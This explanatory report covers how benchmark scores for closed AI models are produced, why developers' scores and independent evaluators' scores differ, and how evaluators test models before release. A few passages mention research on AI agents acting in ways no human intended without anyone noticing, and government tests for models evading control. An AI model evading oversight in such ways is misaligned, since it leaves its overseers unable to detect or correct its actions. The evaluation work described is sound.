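# Independent and developer-reported evaluation of closed AI models, and the role of composite indices

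## What is a benchmark score, and who can produce one for a closed model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models. A benchmark score summarizes how one model did on those tasks, usually as the percentage it solved. Companies quote scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and governments use them to judge what the model can do.

How far an outsider can check a model's score depends on how the developer, the company that trained it, has released it. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. If the developer keeps the file private, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only through an endpoint, a hosted copy that answers requests over the internet. The developer or one of its partners controls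 that copy.

The first scores for a closed model are often developer-reported, meaning that the company that made the model also produced and published the results. Independent scores come from organizations that did not make the model and that chose their own test setup. Some of these organizations begin testing before release, through a private endpoint that the developer opens to selected testers. Some also combine results from several benchmarks into one number, called a composite index. The two most important here are the Intelligence Index (now v5.0.1) from the company Artificial Analysis, which is a weighted average, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the nonprofit Epoch AI, which is a scale fitted statistically to many benchmarks.

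### From a task to a score

FrontierMath, a set of 338 mathematics problems, is a useful example because its developer, Epoch AI, publishes the full instructions that a model receives. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the web page for the 43 most difficult problems, describes the procedure. Software sends the model one problem and the rules. The model may reason at length and run Python code, but each piece of code must finish within 30 seconds. The model can use up to 1,000,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. At 660,000 tokens, the software forces it to submit an answer in its next message.

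The model submits a short Python function, named answer(), that returns its result, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. The grading software runs the function and gives one point for a correct result and none for a wrong one. A model that reasons well but runs out of tokens before answering also gets no points.

The harness is everything around the model in this procedure: the prompt, the tools, the limits, the retries and the grading. Evaluators build their harnesses differently. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company limits an agent (a model that works through a task step by step with tools) to 50 turns in one of its office-software tests and 500 in another, which simulates long business projects. It also resends a failed request up to 30 times so that server faults are not counted as wrong answers.

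Another setting, the model's own reasoning effort, controls how much reasoning it can do before it answers, which changes both the score and the cost. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on abstract puzzles, often repeats a test at several levels of effort. It sometimes has to omit a level because long requests time out, and its policy is to disclose such omissions.

FrontierMath answers suit automatic grading, but business reports do not, so evaluators often grade such work with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge may favour answers from its own family of models, so Artificial Analysis draws each judge for its business-project test from a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Automatic graders have flaws too. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% over 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, a science test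 with four options per question, where random guessing would average 25%. The model often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the grader gave no credit when it could not find the answer letter.

The last step is the average. Most evaluators report pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. If they repeat the test, they average over all the attempts:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

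Here each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a failed one, and k is the total number of attempts. Artificial Analysis gives models three attempts at each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, so a model that succeeds in 99 of the 198 attempts scores 50%. ARC Prize, which caps spending at $10,000 per run, uses one run and does not average.

Scores on small tests are imprecise. Two of the 43 hardest FrontierMath problems are public, and Epoch AI reports results on the other 41, so each of those is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, publishes the usual formula for the standard error of a single run, which divides the standard deviation of the per-question results by the square root of the number of questions. For a model that solves about half of the 41 problems, the standard error is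 roughly 8 percentage points. This doesn't include any change in the score that a different prompt or deployment would have caused.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, doubt that such an average is a measurement. In their example, a grid has 100 models as rows, 1,000 questions as columns, and a 1 or a 0 in every cell. A model's score is the average of its row. They call this scoring, and say that measuring also requires a reason to believe that the number tracks some underlying property, as a column of mercury tracks temperature. Two models can have the same average with their 1s in quite different columns, and the average doesn't show the difference.

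### Secret questions and worn-out tests

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can turn a test of reasoning into a test of recall. Evaluators usually guard against it with a held-out test set, whose questions or answers they keep private. Epoch AI, for example, has published only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems. Vals AI divides most of its benchmarks into three parts: an open set of example tasks, a larger private set that it licenses to companies for their own checks, and a test set that it never shares and uses for its published scores.

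Test questions can't be kept fully secret when evaluating a closed model, because the evaluator must send every question to servers it doesn't control. ARC Prize therefore calls the question set it uses for these models "semi-private". It requires companies to agree not to retain any of the data, acknowledges that some may leak over time, and releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year.

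A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI added a harder set of competition problems when an earlier mathematics test, MATH Level 5, was close to saturation. Answer keys can also contain mistakes, so a model can solve a problem correctly and still lose the point. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. In the hardest tier, which then had 50 problems, it corrected 12 and removed seven. Scores from before that release are therefore not comparable with scores from after it.

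### Three origins of a published score

A published number can come from the developer, from the benchmark's owner, or from a third party that runs other people's tests.

Developers publish scores with their releases, often beside scores for rival models. Mistral AI, a French developer, says in its documentation that it may report benchmarks for its own and competing models, and it lists outside sources such as Artificial Analysis separately as third-party metrics. A developer that runs its own tests chooses the harness, the reasoning effort and the benchmarks that appear in the announcement. Vals AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells an alternative, complains in *About Vals* of "cherry-picked examples" and of test procedures tuned to score well.

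The benchmark's owner is whoever wrote the tasks and holds the answers. When Epoch AI runs FrontierMath or ARC Prize runs its puzzles, the same organization writes the tasks and scores the answers. Ownership matters most for held-out questions, which nobody else can use without the owner's consent.

Third parties run tests that others have written, using the same conditions for many models. Artificial Analysis does this with AutomationBench, a test of office workflows from the software company Zapier, and with GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents from the data company Surge AI. The third party still has to choose how to run and score the test. In its version of AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks and sorts the checks on each into objectives, which the model must achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. Breaking a single guardrail reduces the task's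 score to zero. Zapier keeps its own leaderboard, where a model's score may differ from the one Artificial Analysis reports.

A single website can combine scores of different origins. Artificial Analysis also writes tests, including the business-project one. Epoch AI shows its own runs alongside results from official leaderboards and other primary sources, and labels the source of each figure. It relies on the benchmark's creators to have verified the results it collects. The label can matter a good deal because scores from different sources can differ substantially. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's own 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points.

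### The main evaluators

Three of the organizations that come up most often are companies. One of them, Artificial Analysis, measures models and agents, the cloud services that host them, and the chips they run on. It publishes many of its results for free and sells market intelligence, advice and custom benchmarking to businesses.

Arena, legally Arena Intelligence Inc., began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena until 2026. Users compare models, and Arena ranks the models by those users' preferences, without an answer key. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* describes these evaluations as anonymous and crowd-sourced. Users have cast more than 82 million votes so far.

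Vals AI tests whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Built In's *Vals AI* profile lists the company as founded in 2023 with 12 employees. It also has a composite index, the *Vals Index*, which weights each sector of work by its share of US economic output.

Epoch AI, METR and the ARC Prize Foundation are nonprofits. According to *Our Funding*, Epoch AI relies mainly on donations but also takes paid projects, some of them from AI developers. Benchmarking is one part of its research on the overall course of AI development. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It has mostly measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also examined whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone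 would notice.

The ARC Prize Foundation, founded in 2024 by the researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, tests how well models handle tasks unlike any they have encountered. Its latest benchmark, presented in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), places a model in a small turn-based world without instructions, where it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Human testers could solve all of these worlds.

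Two governments run their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks and evading control. The American evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. Many documents still call it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center concentrates on abilities that bear on national security. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI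 benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one product of this work, a 600-question chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the center to study how models handle knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

### Four senses of "independent"

Nearly all of these bodies call themselves or their work independent. The word can refer to who runs the test, who designed it, who pays, or who decides what the public sees, and a result may be independent in one of these senses but not in another.

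Epoch AI designed and runs the FrontierMath benchmark and is free to publish results for any model, but the benchmark was funded by OpenAI, whose models are among those tested. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the benchmark's core. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, then in preparation, for which it would get only the problem statements. Epoch AI could not share the questions with anyone else without OpenAI's written agreement. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, which it received only after announcing the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known the details of OpenAI's involvement.

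When Epoch AI scores an OpenAI model on FrontierMath, the design of the test, the running of it and the decision to publish the score are all independent of OpenAI. However, OpenAI paid for the questions and has seen most of the answers. This does not prove that OpenAI trained a model on them, but it puts rival developers at a disadvantage and makes the 50 questions whose solutions were withheld from OpenAI a more convincing test.

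A government body's test may be free of the developer's influence and still go unpublished. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reported that the American center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet available to the public. By November, the Associated Press reported in Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the center had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI developers, but it commits to publishing results within 30 days of a model's release or, if the model is already public, within 30 days of the end of the test, and it does not let sponsors delay publication.

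## Why do a developer's scores and independent scores for the same model differ?

A developer and an independent evaluator rarely test a model in the same way, even when they use the same benchmark. Each chooses a prompt, harness, reasoning effort, number of attempts, set of limits and grading method, and any of these choices can change the score. A developer usually wants to show the most its model can do, while an evaluator that compares dozens of models usually wants one setup for all of them, so their scores can be far apart even when both report them honestly.

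### Settings that change a score

The wording of the prompt matters less than it did a few years ago, at least on simple tests. In an essay on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI looked at four public programs for running the science test GPQA Diamond. Each words its instructions differently, and the default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, ranges from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the same setup.

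Worked examples in the prompt usually raise a model's score because they show it what form the answer should take. When Google tested its Gemini models in 2023, it used five examples on one exam and ten on another. Artificial Analysis now uses none, since current models can follow plain instructions.

A developer's prompt can also describe what the graders look for. The coding benchmark FrontierCode checks whether a model's changes to a program meet the standards of a high-quality codebase. According to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for that model, OpenAI ran the model on this test with an extra message that asked for "clean, mergeable code" and discouraged unnecessary test files. OpenAI based the message on a similar one in its coding product and did not tune it for the test, but it did not publish a score without the message.

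More reasoning effort usually raises a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six effort levels. On the foundation's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum, although it scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than at low effort. OpenAI publishes the highest score that a model reached at any level. Choosing the highest score inflates the result even where effort makes no difference, because chance raises some scores and lowers others. If six runs had the same true score and a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest would be nearly 4 points too high on average.

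Tools push scores up too. OpenAI's launch table lists Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 63.8% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Artificial Analysis measured 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis allows no tools on its current version of the exam. Tools may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic's safeguards stopped Fable 5 from answering 9% of the questions, and a weaker model answered them instead.

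An agent's score depends heavily on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness could move GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. Even the programming interface that carries the requests can affect the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user. A model generally scores higher with software that its developer designed for it.

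Limits on time, turns and tokens lower scores, especially for slow models. In one test, OpenAI asked models to exploit 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser within 300 turns, and its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when fewer runs hit the limits.

Leaving out tasks that won't run gives a higher score than counting them as failures. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini, two of its 2025 models, on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of problems with its infrastructure. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could range from 66.8% to 71.4%.

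A new version of a benchmark is usually harder. R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while OpenAI reports 44.5% for the same model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Correcting errors in a benchmark can instead raise scores. When Epoch AI repaired the faulty FrontierMath problems in June 2026, scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

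Strict grading lowers scores. In Epoch AI's runs, a format rule kept Yi-34B-Chat and two small Mistral models below the score expected from guessing. The Mistral models averaged 15% and 13%. When a second model does the grading, the choice of that model can also have a sizable effect on scores.

### One model, three headline figures

The number of attempts, and the rule for combining them, can matter as much as any of these settings. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and that a model solves them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on any one attempt. Suppose also that each task has only two possible answers, so that the correct one wins a vote among five attempts if it appears at least three times. For a task with probability p, the chances of success are:

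majority of five = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

any of five = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

| Kind of task | One attempt (pass@1) | Majority of five | Any of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 68.3% | 99.0% |
| Hard | 20.0% | 5.8% | 67.2% |
| Whole test | 56.7% | 57.7% | 88.7% |

The developer of this model could truthfully announce 57%, 58% or 89%. Voting hardly changes the total because it favors the model's most common answer, which helps on the medium tasks and hurts on the hard ones. It usually works better when many wrong answers are possible, because the wrong votes are then split and the correct answer can win with two votes. "Any of five" is a realistic measure only if someone can tell which of the five answers is correct. For AA-AnalystAgent, one of its extra tests, Artificial Analysis uses a much stricter rule that counts a task only if all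 five attempts succeed, which would give the model in the example 22%.

Models gain less from extra attempts when their failures are concentrated in the same tasks. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reported 88.0% for Astra on one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them, so it must have failed many tasks almost every time. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, and eight (17%) in at least one of them.

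### Gemini Ultra on MMLU, 2023

In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model scored 90.04%, and the exam's creators had estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

Google's Gemini Team (2023) described in *Gemini* how it got this result. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times. If enough of the answers agreed, Google used the most common one. Otherwise, it used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability without writing out any reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

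Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the more usual method, a prompt containing five worked examples. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 with five examples, 2.7 points higher. Google also ran GPT-4 with 32 samples and got 87.29%, which put Gemini Ultra ahead by almost the same margin. Google's report included all four scores, but only Gemini Ultra's 32-sample result supported the claim about human experts.

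Most of the gain came from the rule about agreement. An appendix to the Gemini report gives 84.0% for a single answer, 85.0% for 32 samples without the rule and 90.0% with it. Google said that Gemini performed best with a method that took its uncertainty into account. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, a founder of Artificial Analysis suggested that Google had needed a number that beat GPT-4. The founder remembered the 32 as worked examples, but they were sampled answers. Artificial Analysis decided to run every test itself partly because of cases like this.

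### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, 2024–2025

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI said that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath (The Decoder). Models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the test itself, and o3 scored about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's score might differ from its own because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed the model more computing power while it answered, or tested it on a different set of problems. The benchmark had 180 problems in November 2024, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. TechCrunch reported, in an article reposted by BusinessGhana, that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

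OpenAI attributed the gap between o3's scores to computing power and differences in the model. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had described the December score as the product of "aggressive" computing settings, and that OpenAI had tuned the released model for speed. ARC Prize, which had tested a pre-release version of o3, confirmed that the public model was different.

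The new problems can explain at most part of the gap. A quarter of the original 180 problems is about 45, so if those problems stayed in the larger set of 290, o3 would have scored roughly 16% even if it had failed every new one. Computing power, the harness and the change of model probably account for most of the rest, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, because the version OpenAI released was not the one it had announced.

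### How often the scores agree

A gap as large as o3's seems unusual on simpler tests. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the published ones for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, the best it had tested from each of eight developers. None of the differences was statistically significant. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, while Meta reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and Epoch AI measured 67%.

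The comparison can't rule out a small bias. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a single model's published score would have had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points to stand out. Developers had measured seven of the eight published scores themselves, and a third party had measured the other, for Mistral Large. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, and on average the seven were 1.1 points higher. The comparison included only one model per developer, which left out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's score was 10 points higher than Epoch AI's. GPQA Diamond involves no tools or long tasks, so little in the harness could cause a gap.

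### Two launches of 2026

GPT-6 Astra had one of the widest gaps of 2026, caused by a difference in harnesses. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of turn-based worlds without instructions. ARC Prize measured 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run.

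OpenAI's table lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the standard harness, while Astra's came from OpenAI's own, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", as OpenAI disclosed in a footnote. The like-for-like comparison, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

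Some figures in OpenAI's announcement changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for Fortune. In less than three hours, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, and by the next day it was 83%. OpenAI has since restored it to 87.8%. On a test with 41 scored problems, 87.8%, 78% and 83% correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Astra's rate of false claims on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

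OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it made the changes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes, but wanted companies that revise a score to explain what they changed about the test.

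Scores for Claude Fable 5 can include answers from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations, but it also has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Benchmarks contain more of these subjects than ordinary use does, and Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also show the effect of these switches, with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5.

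The gap was much larger on GPQA Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI measured Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. That difference moved Fable 5 from 2nd to 94th among the models Vals AI had tested. OpenAI later listed Fable 5 at 92.6%, so whoever produced that number can't have counted refusals as failures in the same way.

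The scores match in mathematics, which is not one of the blocked subjects. OpenAI gives Fable 5 a score of 87.8% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI's own run gave 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Both figures correspond to 36 of 41 problems, so OpenAI may have copied Epoch AI's result.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, OpenAI reported a score of 48.7% for Fable 5, while the test's evaluators reported a pass rate of 22.0%. OpenAI gave no explanation, but its score may include credit for partly finished work, which a pass rate excludes.

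### Missing results and rivals' scores

A developer's table of scores can be accurate and still mislead if it omits important results. Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. In 2025, 11 developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks in 139 model releases. Some omissions have a good reason. Google left a language test called LAMBADA out of its Gemini report after finding signs that test data had leaked into the model's training.

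OpenAI's launch table for Astra has 40 rows, and in 13 of them only OpenAI's own models have scores. OpenAI explained the missing scores on three science tests by saying that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 refuse most of the questions. Several other rows are internal tests that nobody else can run. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for one of these, a test of false claims, did not give the number of questions.

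A developer's table can leave out a competitor's higher score. On version 1.4 of Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, OpenAI listed Astra at 67.0, Fable 5 at 67.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 68.1, but gave no score for Fable 5.1, which TNW reported was in first place with 70. OpenAI may not have had that score when it prepared the table, and it did include other results where Astra lost. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, for example, it listed Astra at 61.2 and Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

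Developers also report scores for their rivals' models, which they often copy from leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements. A copied score reflects the rival's setup. For example, R&D World lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Fable 5 at 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the GPT-5.5 score comes from a run with OpenAI's own coding harness. When a developer runs a rival's model instead of copying a score, the developer chooses the settings. OpenAI tested the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, with its own GPT-5.4 as the judge, and let Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused.

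Developers' choices about which scores to report sometimes favor a rival. On two tests, OpenAI credited Anthropic's Fable models with the scores of their less restricted Mythos versions. In its 2023 report, Google gave GPT-4 52.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, although other researchers had published 50.3%. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, OpenAI reported 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1, which Vellum reproduces, lists it at 19.6%.

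### The case for a developer's own harness

Developers argue that a harness built to suit every model can understate what a particular model can do, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this. The standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after every request. The adapter keeps it using documented features available to any programmer, so customers can do the same. The higher score with the adapter may therefore be more useful to someone deciding whether to build a product on Astra.

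Epoch AI accepts part of this argument. It considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but thinks that measuring the limits of what AI can do requires using leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It also warns that evaluators who customize the harness for each model may gradually tune it to the test, which would make the results hard to compare.

A better harness can help a rival's model just as much. OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had built a harness that let Opus 5 clear every level. Much of the apparent gap between Astra and Opus 5 therefore comes from their harnesses. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score, labeled as such. It uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer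 designed for it.

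## How do independent evaluators get access before a model is released?

Developers decide whether to give independent evaluators access to a model before its release. Anthropic let Artificial Analysis test Claude Fable 5 before releasing it on June 9, 2026, and Artificial Analysis published the model's score on v4 of its Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests, the same day. Google and OpenAI have made similar arrangements with Artificial Analysis. The public often learns of such access only from a sentence in the evaluator's launch-day article.

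### From private endpoint to launch-day score

The developer first gives the evaluator access to a private endpoint. The evaluator connects its own harness, runs the same tests it runs on other models, and publishes the results on or near launch day. Once the public endpoint opens, the evaluator can test the model again as an ordinary customer.

The evaluator never sees the model itself. It sends questions to a private endpoint and receives answers, but it can't tell which weights produced them. Micah Hill-Smith, who founded Artificial Analysis with George Cameron, called the endpoint a "black box" in the January 2026 interview with Latent Space.

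When the founders started the website, they paid for all their testing themselves, which came to hundreds of dollars. By June 2026, running the index on a leading model cost more than $4,000, according to Cameron's Conffab talk, *State of the AI Model Landscape*. The company's published cost for each model assumes a single run of each test. It actually spends more because it repeats tests until it can estimate a model's index score to within about one point, at 95% confidence.

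Early access matters more as developers release models faster. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists nine articles about new models between September 16 and October 6. One covers OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. An evaluator that needed a week after release to test GPT-6 Sol would have published its score just as the model was replaced.

Developers benefit too, since they can quote an outside organization's number when they announce a model. Cameron said in June that Anthropic and the chief executives of Nvidia and Google had all cited Artificial Analysis at launches in the preceding weeks.

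### The mystery shopper policy

The model that evaluators test through a private endpoint may not be the one that customers later get. The developer may change it before release, as OpenAI did with o3 after ARC Prize tested an earlier version. A developer could also deliberately give testers a stronger model, or run the same model with more reasoning time than customers get.

Artificial Analysis guards against this with what its founders call a mystery shopper policy. The company registers accounts under domains other than its own and repeats its intelligence and speed tests through them, so that the developer can't identify the tester. Hill-Smith said that the company tells every developer it works with about the policy, and that none has objected.

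If the model scores lower through the hidden account than it did on the private endpoint, the developer has released a weaker model or set it up differently. If the hidden account gets worse results than the company's own account on the same public endpoint, the developer may be giving a known tester special treatment. A developer can easily give one customer faster responses by moving its requests to less busy servers, without changing the model.

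Programmers have raised the same worry about other benchmarks. On the forum Hacker News, ofirpress wrote that developers sometimes give free usage credits to people who run benchmarks, but usually only once a benchmark is popular. Another reader asked whether the developer would then know which requests to give special treatment. A tester who accepts credits generally has to tell the developer which account will use them, and using a hidden account avoids this.

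Random variation limits what the check can detect. Suppose that the private run and the hidden run each have a margin of error of one index point. The margin of error on the difference between them is then

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points

A smaller difference could easily be due to chance. In October 2026, the top two models on v5.0 of the index were one point apart, so a substitution too small for the check to detect could have changed which came first. Comparing results test by test would help if one or two tests accounted for most of the difference.

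A hidden account conceals the evaluator's identity but not the questions, which still pass through the developer's servers. A developer that had already received the questions on a private endpoint could recognize them and send them to a stronger model, and the scores from the private endpoint and the hidden account would match. This would be fraud, and several employees would probably have to know about it, but the mystery shopper policy would not reveal it.

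The policy also doesn't help when every customer gets the same inflated result. Hill-Smith thinks the biggest problem is that developers target what the popular tests measure, so scores can rise faster than general ability. A model trained this way scores just as well when tested through a hidden account. A developer could also serve everyone a strong model in the first week and a cheaper one afterwards, and only later tests would reveal the change.

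The check doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch. A lower score could come from a deliberate swap, a late safety change, a server fault or a different default setting. When the founders described the policy, they gave no figures for how often they run the check or how often the results have differed.

The check compares the private endpoint with the public one, so evaluators can't run it until the public endpoint exists. The launch-day score therefore still rests on trust in the developer when most people read it. How long this lasts depends on how soon the developer opens the model to ordinary accounts.

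### Models tested before release in 2026

Google DeepMind gave Artificial Analysis early access to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) appeared on February 19, the day of the launch, with charts dated February 18, so Artificial Analysis had results at least a day before it published them. The article reported that the model came first on the index, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and led six of the ten tests. But on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, it finished behind four other models, including the open-weight GLM-5.

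In April, OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis unusually detailed pre-release access to GPT-5.5. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), the company could test the model at all five reasoning efforts, from none to "xhigh". Testing only the highest setting would have been enough to show that GPT-5.5 led the index by three points. Testing all five also showed that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort for about a quarter of the cost, roughly $1,200 against $4,800.

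Artificial Analysis published these results on April 23, the day OpenAI announced the model, but programmers could not yet use it through OpenAI's standard interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5* (2026) reported in an April 25 update that this access had opened. For a day or two, no one, including a mystery shopper, could have repeated the index run through an ordinary programmer's account.

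In June, Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis pre-release access to Claude Fable 5, together with the mechanism that passes flagged questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis therefore tested roughly what customers would get. It published two articles on launch day. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) covers only GDPval-AA, where Opus 4.8 took over on 2% of the tasks. The other article gives the full index, on which Fable 5 came first with 64.9. In it, Artificial Analysis (2026) says it "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation".

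A week later, ordinary customers could not use Fable 5 at all, so evaluators had at most about a week to check it covertly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced v4.1 of the index on June 16, Fable 5 led it, but the company noted that the model was "not currently available for use". The new version added tests, which Artificial Analysis must have run on Fable 5 either before the model became unavailable or through access that the public did not have.

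Anthropic also gave Artificial Analysis early access to Fable 5.1, released on September 1. This time Artificial Analysis (2026) used Anthropic's default arrangement, in which Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5 could take over from Fable 5.1. The two Opus models produced about 4% of the text that the company counted in its index run.

In October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index before the public could use it. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports a score of 59 on v5 of the index, one point above Claude Opus 5.5 and two above GPT-6 Astra. Google at first offered Carbon only to selected organizations that defend against cyberattacks, with wider access to follow.

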